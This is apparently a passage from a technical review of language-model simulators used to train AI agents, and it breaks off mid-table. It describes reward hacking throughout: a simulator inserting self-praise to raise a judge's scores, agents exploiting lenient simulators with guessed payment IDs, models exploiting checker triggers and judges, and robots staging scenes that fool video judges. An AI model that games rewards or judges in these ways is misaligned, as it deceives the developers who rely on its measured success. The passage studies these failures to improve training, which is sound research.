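Guo and colleagues come closest to testing how failures in the training data affect a simulator. They collected real requests and responses from RapidAPI, a marketplace for web services, and filtered out most unsuccessful calls. They kept around 10,000 that failed because of a missing or incorrect parameter, so that the simulator would learn to reject such calls. They trained MirrorAPI, a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, on a total of 95,872 examples, some of them synthetic. They then tested it on services that it hadn't seen in training, and GPT-4o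 scored each response from 1 to 10 for how well it followed the documentation and the request.

| Simulator | 200 successful calls | 100 failing calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.93 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 4.45 | 3.72 |
| o1-preview | 7.67 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 2.99 | 1.71 |
| MirrorAPI (Qwen2.5-7B after training) | 6.86 | 8.28 |

o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, was the best of all on successful calls and nearly the worst on failing ones. That is the pattern one would expect from a simulator that writes a plausible success whatever the request. Low scores don't prove this, because a simulator can also score badly by returning the wrong error. But training with some failures helped a great deal. The small model gained 3.9 points on successful calls and 6.6 on failing ones.

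The failing test calls came from the same filtered collection as the training data, so they cover faulty parameters but not cancelled flights. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulator doesn't model connection problems, which often cause real requests to fail and which agents need to handle. They suggest adding such failures by hand or through the prompt.

The lack of failures may have affected one of their results. They compared agents that follow a single line of attempts with agents that back up and try another route after a failure. In an environment simulated by a version of MirrorAPI, backing up helped less than they had expected. GPT-4o solved 30.9% of the tasks with it and 32.0% without it. They think this is probably because fewer tools failed, so there was less to recover from.

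A bad simulator can also make an agent's results worse. Guo and colleagues ran several agents on 158 tasks with the real services and with simulations by GPT-4o and MirrorAPI. The agents did clearly worse in GPT-4o's simulation than with the real services, while their results in MirrorAPI's simulation were close to the real ones. A simulator can accept too many calls and still return content that is useless for the task. The comparison left out tasks whose real tools were unavailable, which removed a source of real failures.

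#### What robot simulators add

*MiraBench*, a robotics benchmark, measures optimism more directly. It takes a robot movement that succeeds and alters it so that it should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object too early. A video model then predicts what happens. The benchmark's "optimism bias" is the share of these altered movements that the model shows succeeding, which amounts to a false-acceptance rate for whole episodes. The share correctly shown failing is called failure preservation.

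MiraBench attributes the lean toward success to robot recordings, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A model trained on them can predict success from the opening image alone and make little use of the movement. One comparison supports this explanation. After further training on successful demonstrations only, the two-billion-parameter DreamDojo model's completion rate on normal tasks rose from 14% to 92%, but its failure preservation fell from 48.7% to 23.1%.

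The larger version of DreamDojo, with 14 billion parameters, doesn't show the same drop. Its failure preservation was 12.8% both before and after the extra training. That score may have been too low to fall much further, but then something other than this training biased the model toward success. The samples also seem small, because all but one of the benchmark's failure-preservation scores match multiples of 1/39. The smaller model's drop may therefore be from 19 of 39 failures preserved to nine.

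A simulator trained on successes can still produce failures. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, built a robot video simulator called Prophet and fine-tuned it on successful demonstrations from the BRIDGE dataset. It still produced realistic failures, such as an arm that stops short of its target or drifts away after touching it. The evidence is example videos, not a failure rate, so Prophet could still be biased toward success most of the time. Before the fine-tuning, it had also been trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories, which may have taught it how movements lead to outcomes.

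Another reason not to apply Prophet's result to software is that a software call may not show whether it will fail. When a robot arm stops short, the motor commands show that it will miss, so a model that follows them closely will predict the failure. But a booking call looks the same whether or not the airline has cancelled the flight, so following it closely would not help a model predict the failure.

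### When the simulator knows the task

Many simulators also receive the agent's task, including Chen and colleagues' and, for office tasks, Li and colleagues'. For web search, the Qwen team gives the simulator an instruction in each training episode that contains the question, the correct answer and an order not to leak the answer, presumably because the team saw leaks as a real risk.

In Gecko, the task influences the simulation in another way, through the starting state. That state comes partly from the task description, so whatever the customer assumes can become true in the simulation. If a customer asks to cancel a reservation that doesn't exist, a state built from that request will probably contain the reservation anyway.

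All of this is documented, but it is an inference that including the task in the simulator's prompt makes it favor success. If the prompt says that the agent wants a seat to Seattle, and the agent then makes a call for one, a confirmation may be the most likely continuation of the text.

One could test this by sending a simulator the same invalid calls with and without the task in the prompt and comparing the false-acceptance rates. The history would have to be chosen carefully, since a search for flights to Seattle reveals most of the goal even without the task. EnvSimBench can't distinguish the two explanations because its models had the state but saw no customer request, so their good performance on failing calls could come from having the state or from not having the goal.

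*MiraBench* suggests that a simulator can lean strongly toward success without a stated goal. Six of its 12 model configurations receive only an opening image and motor commands, with no text. They preserved between 12.8% and 48.7% of the failures, compared with 30.8% to 87.2% for the six that receive text. In the failure tests the text describes the failure, so this difference doesn't show that text generally makes a simulator more accurate. The image may also imply the goal, since a robot hand next to a milk carton is probably about to lift it.

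### Self-praise under a language-model judge

Developers can also train the simulator itself with reinforcement learning, which requires a reward for its predictions. The Qwen team had a language model score each predicted response from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. The simulator began to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions and to repeat key terms from the scoring model's prompt. This raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate.

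This is the most directly documented of the possible causes, because the team saw training produce the success messages. Such a message does little harm after a valid call, but after a rejected call it is an invented confirmation that the agent reads as part of the tool's response. The observation doesn't establish how often that happened, so an effect on the false-acceptance rate is still an inference.

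The team used three countermeasures:

- **Checks by code.** Some training examples come with a program that marks the prediction as right or wrong. Praise can't influence the program. The team combined the judge's scores and the program's verdicts in a ratio of nine to one, so the judge still supplies most of the reward.
- **Exact matching where possible.** The judge's prompt sorts the content of a response into types. Output that follows strictly from the action, such as the result of a computation, has to match exactly, and praise in its place earns nothing.
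- **Separating the prediction from the reasoning.** The simulator reasons in writing before it predicts. A program passes only the marked prediction to the judge, so praise in the reasoning has no effect. This does nothing about praise inside the prediction itself, which the first two measures have to catch.

The second measure could also miss some lenient transitions. In the team's benchmark, facts that were already in the environment before the episode began only need to be plausible and in the right format, because a simulator can't know, say, the exact version of every installed program. Whether a flight is running on 20 May is arguably such a fact, so a judge that applied the rule literally could give full marks to a confirmation for a cancelled flight. The instructions for judging coding tasks guard against this by requiring the correct success or failure status, so the problem may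 be smaller in practice.

RWML avoids the judge altogether. It compares the predicted response $\hat{s}$ with the real one $s$ using an embedding model $E$, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between the two is

$$d(\hat{s}, s) = 1 - \cos\big(E(\hat{s}), E(s)\big),$$

and the prediction earns a reward of 1 if the distance is below a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. Adding praise that the real response doesn't contain should generally increase the distance, so this kind of flattery no longer pays.

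*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* compares this embedding-distance reward with scores from a language-model judge that was also given the real response. After training with embedding distance, the agent completed 32.6% of ALFWorld tasks. With a judge that gave either 0 or 1, it completed 14.5%, hardly more than the 13.0% it completed without this training. With a judge that could give partial credit, it completed only 3.6%. On τ²-bench, embedding distance also scored higher, at 38.8% compared with 31.3% and 33.7% for the two judges.

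In one example, the judge mistakenly gave a perfect score to a prediction that named no objects. The agent was about to walk to a kitchen countertop, and the prediction was that the next observation would describe the contents of the countertop or mention anything special about it. The real response listed the objects on it, including an apple, some bread and two knives.

These results concern an agent that learns to predict its environment, not a separate simulator that other agents train against. They show that training on a judge's scores can work poorly, but they don't measure leniency. Embedding distance may also miss a small error that changes the outcome. "Your booking is confirmed" and "Your booking is not confirmed" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model may well place them close together.

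In the RWML study, people graded the predictions and allowed only errors that wouldn't affect the agent's next decision. By this standard, accuracy rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-bench. These figures were lower than those from the automatic test, which used embedding distance, so that test passed some predictions with errors that mattered.

For tools that return structured data, the test on τ²-bench is even looser. The model only has to predict the names and types of the fields, not their values. If one field holds a flight's status, the model gets the same reward for predicting "available" as for predicting "cancelled".

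## How training exploits a lenient simulator

A benchmark tests a simulator on a fixed set of calls, but an agent in training keeps changing what it does. Each update makes rewarded actions more likely, so the agent shifts toward whatever the simulator rewards most often. If that includes an action that the real system rejects, the agent can come to use it routinely, even if the simulator rarely made that mistake in testing.

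### When a shortcut beats the careful route

Suppose an airline agent has to book a flight and charge a card saved in the customer's profile. The careful route is to look up the profile, copy the payment ID and then book, which succeeds 60% of the time in both the simulator and the real system. The failures have other causes, such as picking the wrong flight. The shortcut is to skip the lookup and guess the payment ID. The real booking tool checks the ID against the profile, so guessing works only 5% of the time.

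Let $f$ be the simulator's false-acceptance rate for this one shortcut. If the simulator also recognises the guesses that really work, the shortcut's success rate in simulation is $0.05 + 0.95f$. It beats the careful route when

$$0.05 + 0.95f > 0.60, \quad\text{so}\quad f > \frac{0.55}{0.95} \approx 0.58.$$

Below 58%, training favours the lookup. Above 58%, it favours the guess, which is twelve times less likely to work in the real system.

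Suppose the careful route has a real success rate of $c$ and the shortcut, guessing, has a real success rate of $s$. Guessing succeeds more often in the simulator than the careful route once the simulator accepts more than $(c-s)/(1-s)$ of the bad guesses. This threshold falls as the task gets harder. With $s = 0.05$, it is 89% when the careful route works 90% of the time and 16% when it works 20% of the time.

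Now suppose the simulator accepts 80% of the bad guesses, so guessing succeeds 81% of the time in simulation. At first, the agent guesses in 2% of its attempts. In a crude model of training, the developer keeps the episodes that succeeded in simulation each round and trains the agent to guess and look up in the same proportions as in those episodes. The ratio of guesses to lookups then grows by a factor of 0.81/0.60 = 1.35 per round.

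| Round | Attempts using the shortcut | Success in simulation | Real success | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 60.4% | 58.9% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 61.8% | 55.4% | 6.4% |
| 10 | 29.1% | 66.1% | 44.0% | 22.1% |
| 15 | 64.8% | 73.6% | 24.4% | 49.2% |
| 20 | 89.2% | 78.7% | 10.9% | 67.8% |

A developer who checked the simulator before training would find it 98.5% accurate. By round 20, the unchanged simulator is wrong about two thirds of the episodes, because the agent now mostly does the one thing that the simulator gets wrong. Meanwhile, the simulated success rate has risen steadily, so the agent appears to be learning.

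### Searching among many shortcuts

The 58% threshold is less reassuring than it may sound, because it applies to only one shortcut. A simulator's overall false-acceptance rate averages over many kinds of invalid action, and an agent can try many of them. It might guess a payment ID, reuse an old reservation number or cancel a booking without checking who owns it.

Suppose there are 20 different invalid shortcuts, and each has an independent 10% chance of being one that the simulator reliably accepts. The probability that at least one works is

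$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

If a test tried all 20 equally often, the expected false-acceptance rate would be 10%. Another simulator could have the same rate by accepting each invalid call with 10% probability. There, each shortcut would succeed only 14.5% of the time (assuming the same 5% real success rate), and training would still favor the lookup. So training in two simulators with the same average accuracy can produce very different agents.

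The 88% figure assumes that the shortcuts are independent. If a single gap in the simulator's prompt determined all 20 cases, they would all work or all fail together, and the probability would be 10%. The agent also has to try an accepted shortcut often enough for training to reinforce it.

Experiments with flawed answer checkers support the distinction between random and repeatable errors. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) used a variant of GRPO to train two small language models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They added errors to the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result.

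Repeatable errors did much more damage. One checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", so the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training with a correct checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of mostly sound reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

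A checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted near misses in only one direction. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

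Some errors turned out to be harmless. Triggers that were rare at first and tended to accompany wrong answers became rarer during training. Gupta and Joshi also report that the model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. In another study they review, incomplete tests for programming tasks accepted some wrong programs. These false passes raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new tasks barely changed and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 training steps.

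Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, offer a theory of why random errors do so little harm. In their mathematical model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends only on

$$J = h - f,$$

where $h$ is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. If $J$ is positive, the model improves and errors only cost time. If $J$ is negative, the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the model worse. Their experiments on Python programming tasks found the switch at zero, as predicted.

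For a simulator that recognises every real success and accepts 10% of invalid actions, $J$ is 0.9, which predicts only slightly slower learning. This prediction fits the simulator with random errors, but not the one that reliably accepts a couple of the 20 shortcuts, because the agent can concentrate on those. The shortcut threshold is based on a comparison similar to Rad and colleagues', but applies to one route at a time.

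Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for agents that act over many steps, so applying these results to simulated websites and booking systems is an inference.

### Equal credit for true and false successes

GRPO computes advantages from the rewards alone, so a false success gets the same advantage as a true one in the same group. Suppose the agent tries a booking task eight times, with three true successes, three false successes and two failures that the simulator detects. The simulator reports six successes, so the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the six gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.75)/0.43 \approx 0.58$.

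| Episodes | Advantage with correct rewards | Advantage with the simulator's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 true successes | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| 3 false successes | −0.77 | +0.58 |
| 2 recognised failures | −0.77 | −1.73 |

The error benefits false successes the most, but it also distorts the other scores. A true success gets less than half the credit it should, and an attempt that followed the careful route but got one detail wrong counts against that route more than twice as heavily as it should.

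The effect is strongest on tasks that the agent can't yet do. A group of eight failed episodes would normally teach it nothing, but if the simulator wrongly marks one as a success, that episode gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. Everything the agent learns from the task then comes from the simulator's mistake.

At the other extreme, learning stops once the simulator accepts nearly everything. When Egashira and colleagues trained models with the checker that accepted near misses, nearly every answer earned the reward by about step 50, and accuracy stalled below the level that training with a correct checker would have reached.

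An agent can learn a shortcut that earns less than the best available route, as long as the shortcut earns more than the other routes the agent tries. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) used GRPO to train agents in small text-based grid worlds. In one of them, Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps but earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles in the right direction. The agents learned to step back and forth over a single tile. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter agents earned about 22 points this way, although completing laps could have earned about 50.

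The agents never tried the lap, so GRPO had nothing better to compare the loop with. More precise credit for individual steps didn't help in the two grid worlds where Çağatan and Zhao tested it. A bonus for varied output didn't stop the behavior either. In another grid world, a prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the shortcut.

These environments run on code and their reward flaws are intentional, so the experiments don't measure how often a language-model simulator makes mistakes. But they suggest that the 58% threshold is too optimistic for an agent that rarely takes the careful route.

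### Judges that read only the transcript

Many simulated environments have no final database to check, so a judge decides from the transcript whether the agent succeeded. Suppose the simulator accepts a guessed payment ID. The transcript then contains a booking call, an invented reservation number and a message telling the customer that the flight is booked. Even a careful judge may call this a success, because the simulator never wrote the error message that would have been the best evidence of failure. Testing the judge on transcripts from real environments wouldn't reveal the problem, because those transcripts would contain the error message.

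A judge given the airline's procedures might still detect that the agent never looked up the profile. How much this helps depends on whether the judge and the simulator err on the same cases. Suppose the simulator accepts 20% of bad guesses and the judge misses 20% of skipped lookups. Then 4% of bad guesses become false successes if the errors are independent, and 20% do if the judge misses exactly the cases the simulator accepted.

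Using one model both to write responses and to grade episodes, as Li and colleagues do in Simia-RL, probably pushes the result toward the higher figure. A payment ID that looks plausible to the model when it writes the response may also look plausible when it grades the episode. Using a different model as the grader may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models make such similar errors that together they count as only about two independent votes. Liu and colleagues describe a "circular validation problem" in training data that language models both generate and label, and they avoid it by using labels checked by programs.

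Agents can also exploit a judge directly. In one study reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, the judge tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". In another study they reviewed, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

#### Perceived and true success in robots

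*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots that began with random movements, and the only reward was a model's estimate of their progress from video. It tested several such models as judges on up to 40 tasks, in four sets of physics simulations and on a real robot. For each task, it compared perceived success, based on the judge's highest progress estimate, with true success, based on the highest real reward the robot reached.

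When GPT-5 or Gemini-3-Pro was the judge, most failed tasks had high perceived success but low true success. These judges sometimes mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, or a gripper near an object for a grasp, and the robots learned to create such scenes. The robots succeeded at least 50% of the time on seven tasks with GPT-5, five with Gemini, and 24 with SOLE-R1, a much smaller model trained specifically to judge progress.

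SOLE-R1, by contrast, mostly failed because its scores were too flat or noisy for the robot to learn from, although it usually identified unsuccessful attempts correctly.

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 episodes by hand and recorded the main error in each failure. Hallucinated success was the main error in 42% of the failures with GPT-5, 38% with Gemini-3-Pro and 9% with SOLE-R1. The 100 episodes covered all the judges, so each percentage comes from a small sample.

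The judge's training data also mattered. Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 only on expert robot episodes and copies of them with some parts played backwards. Robots exploited this version more often because it overrated scenes that merely looked close to success. This fits the suspicion that simulators trained on recordings without failures predict success too often.

All these judges watched accurate video, so the false successes came from the judges alone. In an environment simulated by a language model, the transcript itself can be false, so even a judge as cautious as SOLE-R1 could be misled. But many of the errors were visual, so the percentages don't apply to judges that read text.

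#### What a biased reward costs

*Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* gives a mathematical account of training on estimated rewards. It splits the estimate's error into a systematic bias and random noise, and bounds how far the trained agent can end up below the best achievable score:

$$\text{gap} \le \varepsilon(T) + O(B^2) + O(\sigma^2).$$

The first term shrinks as the number of training steps $T$ grows. Taking smaller steps can reduce the noise term, which depends on the standard deviation $\sigma$. The bias term stays the same however long training lasts. $B$ is the largest bias on any episode, not the average, which matters for an agent that can seek out the simulator's worst errors. The whole expression is an upper bound, so an agent may do better than this.

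In the paper's experiments, agents improved even when trained on a biased reward. The agents wrote programs for machine-learning competitions, and a copy of the same base model predicted how well each program would score. Training only on these predictions raised the agents' average leaderboard percentile on new competitions from 7.3 to 12.9 for the 4-billion-parameter version and from 9.6 to 16.1 for the 9-billion-parameter version. Training on real results raised it to 15.2 and 18.8. The predictions therefore produced about 70% of the improvement that real results did, though it isn't clear how much of the remaining gap came from leniency and how much from noise.

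### Exploitation and missing practice

An early example of an agent exploiting a learned simulator appears in *World Models* (2018). Ha and Schmidhuber trained a small agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing at all in some episodes. It could also make fireballs disappear, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out isn't possible in the real game.

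Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such an agent usually reaches situations far from the data the simulator was trained on, where the simulator's predictions are wrong. In their survey of text-based world models, Li and colleagues call the same problem in language-model simulators "hallucination drift".

A later version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), also describes a failure that did not require the agent to discover a trick. With the simulator's temperature set very low, the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so it had no reason to learn to dodge.

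A booking agent likewise gets no practice handling errors if the simulator leaves them out. Suppose each call to the real system has an independent 5% chance of a temporary error, such as a payment timeout, and a task takes ten calls. The agent will then encounter at least one error in about 40% of its real tasks ($1 - 0.95^{10}$).

Exploitation tends to get worse with training. As the agent uses the accepted shortcut more often, the gap between simulated and real success grows, as in the table of 20 rounds. Lack of practice can hurt the agent from the start, and more training in the same simulator won't fix it. It may even weaken good habits the agent already had. For example, if checking a payment never changes the outcome, the agent earns no reward for checking, and a limit on the number of steps would favor skipping the check.

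Missing practice is also harder to detect by replay. If the developer replays a simulated booking in the real system on a day without timeouts, the booking will succeed. The weakness shows only when an error occurs and the agent has to choose its next action.

### Supervised training on simulated episodes

An agent trained by supervised fine-tuning cannot probe the simulator during training, so the damage depends on which episodes the developer keeps. In the booking example, 2% of the initial episodes used a guessed payment ID. If the developer keeps only the episodes that succeeded in simulation, episodes with a guessed ID make up 2.7% of the training data. Filtering by real outcomes would reduce that share to 0.2%.

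A single round therefore passes the shortcut on without amplifying it much. The danger comes when the developer repeatedly trains the agent, collects new episodes from it and filters them with the same simulator. The table of 20 rounds describes this procedure.

Even a few examples of cheating may matter if reinforcement learning follows. Gupta and Joshi review an experiment in which six models first trained on recorded solutions, only 1.2% of which cheated the test program. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all. Without the recorded solutions, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance levelled off. The experiment involved few models, but the results suggest that copying shortcuts can help a model learn to cheat in later training.

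A lack of practice at recovering from errors affects supervised training just as much, because an agent can't copy a recovery that isn't in the data. When a language model writes an entire episode, errors appear only if the model includes them.

#### Dancing in a closet

*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a simulator's mistake can end up in supervised training data. In the paper's method, a model first plays a text adventure several times. A "teacher", which is the same model with a record of those attempts in its prompt, then chooses actions, and a "student" without the record learns to copy its choices. In some versions, the same model also acts as the simulator, with a different prompt.

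In one simulated episode of the game Detective, the teacher is in a closet and enters "dance" as a deliberately silly action. The simulator's output states that the teacher can't dance there, but also that the teacher's score has gone up by ten points. The teacher then tries "sing", on the reasoning that amusing actions earn points.

The simulator correctly rejected the action in words but gave it a false reward, which the teacher followed. No training took place between the two actions, so a false reward can change an agent's behaviour within a single episode. Training could then make the change permanent, because the student learns from the teacher's choices, which would include "sing". Gou and colleagues present the episode as an illustration and don't estimate how often such errors occur.

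They do measure how simulated responses affect the student overall, by comparing three versions of the method. In the one-step version, the teacher chooses an action at a point in a real recorded game, and the example ends before the simulator responds. In the branch version, the simulator responds once and the teacher chooses a second action. In the full version, the teacher makes up to 100 choices in a simulated game. The scores below show how much of the teacher's advantage the student gained, where 0% means no improvement over the untrained model and 100% means the student did as well as the model with the record in its prompt.

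| Game | One step, no simulated response | Branch, one simulated response | Full simulated game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acorncourt | 83.1% | 170.9% | – |
| Balances | 80.2% | 24.1% | – |
| Detective | 86.7% | 68.1% | 19.2% |
| Enter | 68.9% | −6.0% | – |
| Inhumane | 100.0% | 29.4% | – |
| Average | 83.8% | 57.3% | – |

In four of the five games, adding a single simulated response made the student worse, and in Enter the student did slightly worse than the untrained model. The exception was Acorncourt, where the branch version did far better than the one-step version and also beat the model with the record in its prompt. Without Acorncourt, the averages would be 84% for the one-step version and 29% for the branch version. Only Detective has a result for the full simulated game, and it is far lower than the other two.

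The comparison covers every kind of simulator error, so it can't show how much of the damage came from leniency. In another episode of Detective, for example, the simulator described the closet and then added an action, taking a pistol, as if it were the player. The one-step version avoids all such errors, but its examples don't include what happens after the teacher's new choice.

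## Whether agents trained in simulation succeed in reality

In most published tests, agents trained in simulation do better in the real environment than they did before the training, and sometimes as well as agents trained there. This is despite the concern that a lenient simulator could teach shortcuts that fail in the real system. But when researchers replay simulated successes in the real environment, a large share can fail. These findings are compatible because the tests measure how well the trained agents perform in the real environment, while the replays check whether actions that succeeded in simulation also work there.

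### Replay and the consistency ratio

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Word to World*, fine-tuned small language models to simulate several text environments. Three follow fixed rules: ALFWorld (household chores), SciWorld (simple laboratory experiments) and TextWorld (adventure games). A fourth, WebShop, is a mock online store in which the agent must find and buy a product that matches a description. The simulators were trained on records of GPT-4o acting in these environments, including its failed attempts.

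Seven agents, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then attempted tasks in the real and simulated environments. The researchers replayed each simulated episode in the real environment and calculated a consistency ratio. This ratio is the success rate of the replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acted directly in the real environment.

With a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, the average ratio was 96% in ALFWorld, 91% in SciWorld and 92% in TextWorld. In WebShop it was 67%, and six of the seven agents were below 80%. A WebShop simulator has to invent search results for a catalogue it can't see, so the agent may choose a product that isn't there. (Starting the simulation from real search results raised GPT-4o's ratio from 56% to nearly 100%.)

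### Recovering the false-success rate

The ratio compares replays with the agent's direct attempts and doesn't use the simulator's success labels, so a ratio of 96% doesn't mean that 96% of simulated successes were genuine. If the simulator labeled every episode a success and the agent chose the same actions, the ratio would be the same.

The false-success rate compares replays with simulated successes. *From Word to World* doesn't report it, but the published success rates give a minimum:

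$$\text{false-success rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\text{replayed success rate}}{\text{simulated success rate}}.$$

Suppose 50 of 100 simulated episodes succeed, but only 37 of the 100 replays do. At least 13 of the 50 successes are then false. There could be more, because some of the 37 successful replays may come from episodes that the simulator counted as failures. If the simulator counts every episode as a success, this minimum is the exact number of false successes.

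| Environment and agent | Direct real success | Simulated success | Replayed success | Consistency ratio | False-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, average | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 | Minimum of 0% |
| SciWorld, average | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 | At least 2% |
| SciWorld, GPT-4-turbo | 36.8% | 50.0% | 36.6% | 0.99 | At least 27% |
| TextWorld, average | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 | At least 8% |
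| TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini | 97.4% | 100% | 69.4% | 0.71 | 31% |
| WebShop, average | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 | At least 8% |
| WebShop, GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 12.2% | 12.2% | 0.58 | Minimum of 0% |

GPT-4-turbo has an almost perfect consistency ratio in SciWorld, although more than a quarter of its simulated successes are false. GPT-4.1 has a poor ratio in WebShop, but its simulated and replayed success rates are equal, so there is no sign that the simulator overestimates its success. The WebShop simulator is mostly too hard, since agents on average succeed less often in it than in the real store.

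The two measures can move in opposite directions. Another SciWorld experiment compared a simulator trained on 4,000 recordings of GPT-4o with one trained on 1,000 recordings of each of four agents. Four other agents then tried both simulators. The average consistency ratio was 0.83 with the first simulator and 0.91 with the second, which the paper presents as evidence that varied recordings help.

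However, replayed success hardly changed, from 33.3% to 33.7%, while simulated success rose from 25.9% to 43.5%. The agents' direct success rate was 37.2%, so the first simulator reported too few successes and the second too many. At least 22% of the second simulator's reported successes were false. The varied recordings did help the weakest agent, GPT-4o-mini, whose replayed success rose from 6.2% to 10.3%.

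Replay is also a harsh test, because the agent can't react to what happens. Suppose a simulated search returns a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent books it. The replay will fail, even though the agent was right to search first and then book a listed flight. Rewarding this false success doesn't teach the agent a bad habit, unlike rewarding a guessed payment ID. A false-success rate from replay counts both kinds of false success.

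### Matching the tasks

An average can also hide large differences between individual tasks. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a *pairwise* consistency ratio, which is the share of tasks solved directly by the agent in the real environment that are also solved by replaying its simulated actions.

One test of the simulators from *From Word to World* used 200 WebShop tasks. Qwen3-8B solved 29 of them directly in WebShop, and 24 of its simulated runs succeeded when replayed there, so the ordinary ratio was 24/29, or 0.83. Only ten tasks were in both groups, so the pairwise ratio was 10/29, or 0.345. GPT-4o's pairwise ratio was 0.76.

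The pairwise ratio starts from real successes, so it doesn't measure false success either. But Huang and colleagues also report how often simulated and real verdicts agree on individual tasks, which is enough to calculate the rate of false success for several agents in TextWorld. The table gives this rate by two standards. Under the first, a simulated success is false if the agent fails the same task when it acts in the real game. Under the second, it is false if the agent's simulated actions fail on replay.

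| Agent | Direct real success | Simulated success | False by direct attempt | False by replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0% | 42.5% | 100% | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.5% | 37.5% | 92% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0% | 100% | 13% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 100% | 3% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 100% | 0.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

(The paper describes the failures of the two smallest agents as replay failures, but the counts match their direct attempts.)

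The smallest agent solved none of the real games, yet the simulator recorded it as solving 85 of 200. That is the clearest published case of a simulator making a weak agent look capable. A high replay failure rate, however, doesn't show that an agent is incompetent. Qwen3-32B wins nearly every real game, but half of its winning simulated runs fail on replay. Its actions in those runs suited a partly hallucinated game, and in the real game it would have received different responses and acted differently.

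In WebShop, simulation produced both false failures and false successes. Four Qwen agents hit the 50-step limit in 82% to 97% of simulated episodes, but never in the real store. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulator, which doesn't reliably signal that a purchase is complete, and partly to agents that get stuck in loops on long pages. Even so, 21 of Qwen3-32B's 38 simulated successes were on tasks that it failed in the real store.

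#### Rewarding the simulator for its effect on the agent

Huang and colleagues then trained the simulators further with a reward based on what an agent would do next. A fixed reference agent, Qwen3-8B, reads the real response and the simulated one, and estimates how probable the next recorded action is after each. The reward is

$$R = -\left|\bar{\ell}_{\text{pred}} - \bar{\ell}_{\text{real}}\right|,$$

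where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability per token of that action. The simulator loses reward if its response makes the recorded action less likely than the real response does, and also if it makes the action too obvious.

A test on 100 samples shows why a behaviour-based score can work better than comparing words. Removing the item the agent needed next left a word-overlap score of 0.961. Removing irrelevant items, which was harmless, gave a lower score of 0.803. The behaviour-based score ranked the two changes correctly, giving the harmful one 0.100 and the harmless one 0.763.

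The new training improved the pairwise ratio in 13 of 16 combinations of agent, environment and simulator and left it unchanged in the other three. For Qwen3-8B in WebShop, the ratio rose from 0.345 to 0.483. In TextWorld, false successes fell from 85 to 19 for the smallest agent and from 69 to 34 for the next smallest.

The false-success rates of these two agents hardly moved, because the agents can solve almost none of the tasks. All 19 of the smallest agent's remaining successes were false, as were 34 of the other agent's 39. If an agent's real success rate is zero, its false-success rate is 100% even when the simulator counts only one episode as a success. The share of real failures that the simulator counted as successes did improve, falling from 42.5% to 9.5% for the smallest agent. Comparisons between simulators should therefore report this share as well as the false-success rate.

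### Training in simulation, testing on real code

The agents in these replay studies didn't learn from the simulators, so the studies don't show whether agents trained in simulation succeed in reality, which is what matters to developers. Li and colleagues test this with Simia-RL, a reinforcement-learning method that uses o4-mini as both simulator and judge.

The main comparison uses OfficeBench, a set of office tasks with programs such as Word, Excel and a calendar. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned a Qwen2.5-7B agent on simulated episodes. They then trained it for 64 steps with GRPO on tasks that need one program, either in simulation or in the real environment, and tested it on tasks that need two or three.

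| Agent | Two programs | Three programs |
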